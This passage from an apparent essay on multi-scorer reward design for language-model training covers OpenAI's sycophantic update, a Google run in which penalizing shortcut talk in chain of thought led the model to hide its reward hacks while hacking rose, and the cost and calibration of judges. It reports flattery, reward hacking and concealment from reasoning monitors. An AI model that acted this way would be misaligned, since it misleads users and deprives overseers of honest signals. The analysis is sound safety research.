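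OpenAI's account doesn't describe anyone finding the fault that way. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company's automated tests generally looked good, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so this one may have shared the bias of the new reward signal. The company released the update despite the testers' doubts. The problem became clear after two days of monitoring early use, including user feedback, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

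This case counts against two steps of the debugging argument. The fault did not show up in the measures OpenAI relied on, because none of them measured flattery. Adding one signal also changed how much another influenced training. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but those tests did not show the effect of combining the changes. OpenAI gave this explanation within a week of the release and called it an early assessment, so the exact contribution of the ratings is uncertain.

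### A penalty on the wrong text

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a single penalty, for taking shortcuts, was accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Such a penalty is meant to make the model take fewer shortcuts, but a model can also avoid it by no longer mentioning them.

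Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reproduces, gives the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features associated with hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

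If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reward was calculated without the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention its hacks less often.

Separate measurements were essential here, because someone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when the solutions showed that it had risen. But these measurements came from an analysis of the run, not from separate scores in its reward. The wording became misleading because training had penalized it. The same can happen to any score used both as a reward and to detect faults, since training pushes the policy to keep the score from signaling a fault.

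Similar mistakes have apparently happened elsewhere. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research criticizes Anthropic for several such accidents. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. Redwood Research doesn't regard the accidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, and adds that the company's risk report relied little on being able to monitor this reasoning.

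DeepSeek's problem with its helpfulness model is a clearer example of a fault that developers traced to one reward signal. As in the Google case, they noticed the fault through evidence from outside the reward. In both cases, developers needed several measurements to see the fault, but they didn't need to train the policy on all of them.

### Replacing one scorer

Replacing a faulty scorer is often harder than replacing a part of ordinary software that has the same kind of input and output, because two scorers can use the same scale very differently. In Sunkavalli's audit, 12 judges' average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, although all the judges tracked the human scores about equally well.

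New versions of the same model can differ almost as much. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted by 19 to 133 points. The largest shift came from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, which scored much more harshly.

How a harsher scorer affects training depends on how the scores are combined. If the reward is a sum and training uses GRPO, a scorer that lowers every score by the same amount changes nothing, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. The same shift can change the result if answers must reach a minimum score. If a new factuality scorer is harsher by 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1, an answer that used to get 0.70 gets about 0.57 and fails a minimum of 0.6.

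The shift may also vary with quality. On two of the four sets of English essays, every judge was harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, compared with human raters. One set showed no such pattern, and the other showed the reverse. A factuality scorer that was harsher on strong answers would narrow the gap between its scores for good and bad answers. If the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3, factuality loses 40% of its influence on a weighted sum unless the developer raises its weight.

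Repairing the reward doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, training went back to rewarding correctness alone, but the policy kept guessing. Developers may have to return to an earlier copy of the policy and train it again. Even if they change only one scorer, they should expect the other scores to change too, because the policy responds to all the scorers at once. This happened when Wu and colleagues removed one scorer at a time.

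### The cost of keeping many scorers

Each scorer needs trustworthy examples to calibrate it. In Sunkavalli's audit, the typical error of a judge's score was 191 points out of 1,000 before calibration. Using human scores to correct each judge's average reduced it as follows:

| Essays scored by people | Typical error after correction |
|---|---|
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Most of the benefit of calibration came from the first few essays, and the remaining error was large. That error matters most for rules with a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, one cheap, harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of the essays. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misjudged about a quarter of them. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge made the scores more consistent but didn't correct its bias.

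A panel of three scorers with 100 examples each would need about 300 human ratings, and probably more if it had to cover medicine, law and casual conversation. Developers can reuse these examples to detect changes in a scorer. In the audit, scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest shift needed about 100 essays. Developers also have to plan for losing access to a scorer, as happened during the audit when a provider withdrew one of the 12 models. Running scorers on their own computers avoids this problem, but developers then have to maintain them.

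Computing costs depend heavily on the type of scorer. Suppose each training step uses 64 prompts with 16 answers each, and three scorers give every answer one verdict. Over 500 steps, that makes about 1.5 million verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch measured the cost of 5,003 verdicts from several judges, and scaling up their figures gives these rough estimates:

| Judge | Cost of 1.5 million verdicts |
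|---|---|
| Jev, a decision model that writes no text | $19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $560 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,280 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $6,290 |

Longer answers would cost more, and ten criteria per scorer would mean ten times as many verdicts, but a large developer could easily afford this for one run. Testing would probably be the greater expense, because scorers can interact in ways that don't show up in their separate scores. Training a policy on every combination of scorers would take seven runs for three scorers and 1,023 for ten.

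Developers can avoid much of this by training on a few scores and using others only for monitoring. Monitoring scorers don't have to rate every answer. Ten additional scorers that each rate 200 answers every 20 steps would add an average of 100 verdicts per step, compared with 3,072 for the three scorers in the reward. Since training doesn't optimize the monitoring scores directly, they are also more likely to keep measuring what they were designed to measure. That protection weakens if developers train many versions and always keep the one with the best monitoring scores, because this selection optimizes those scores indirectly.
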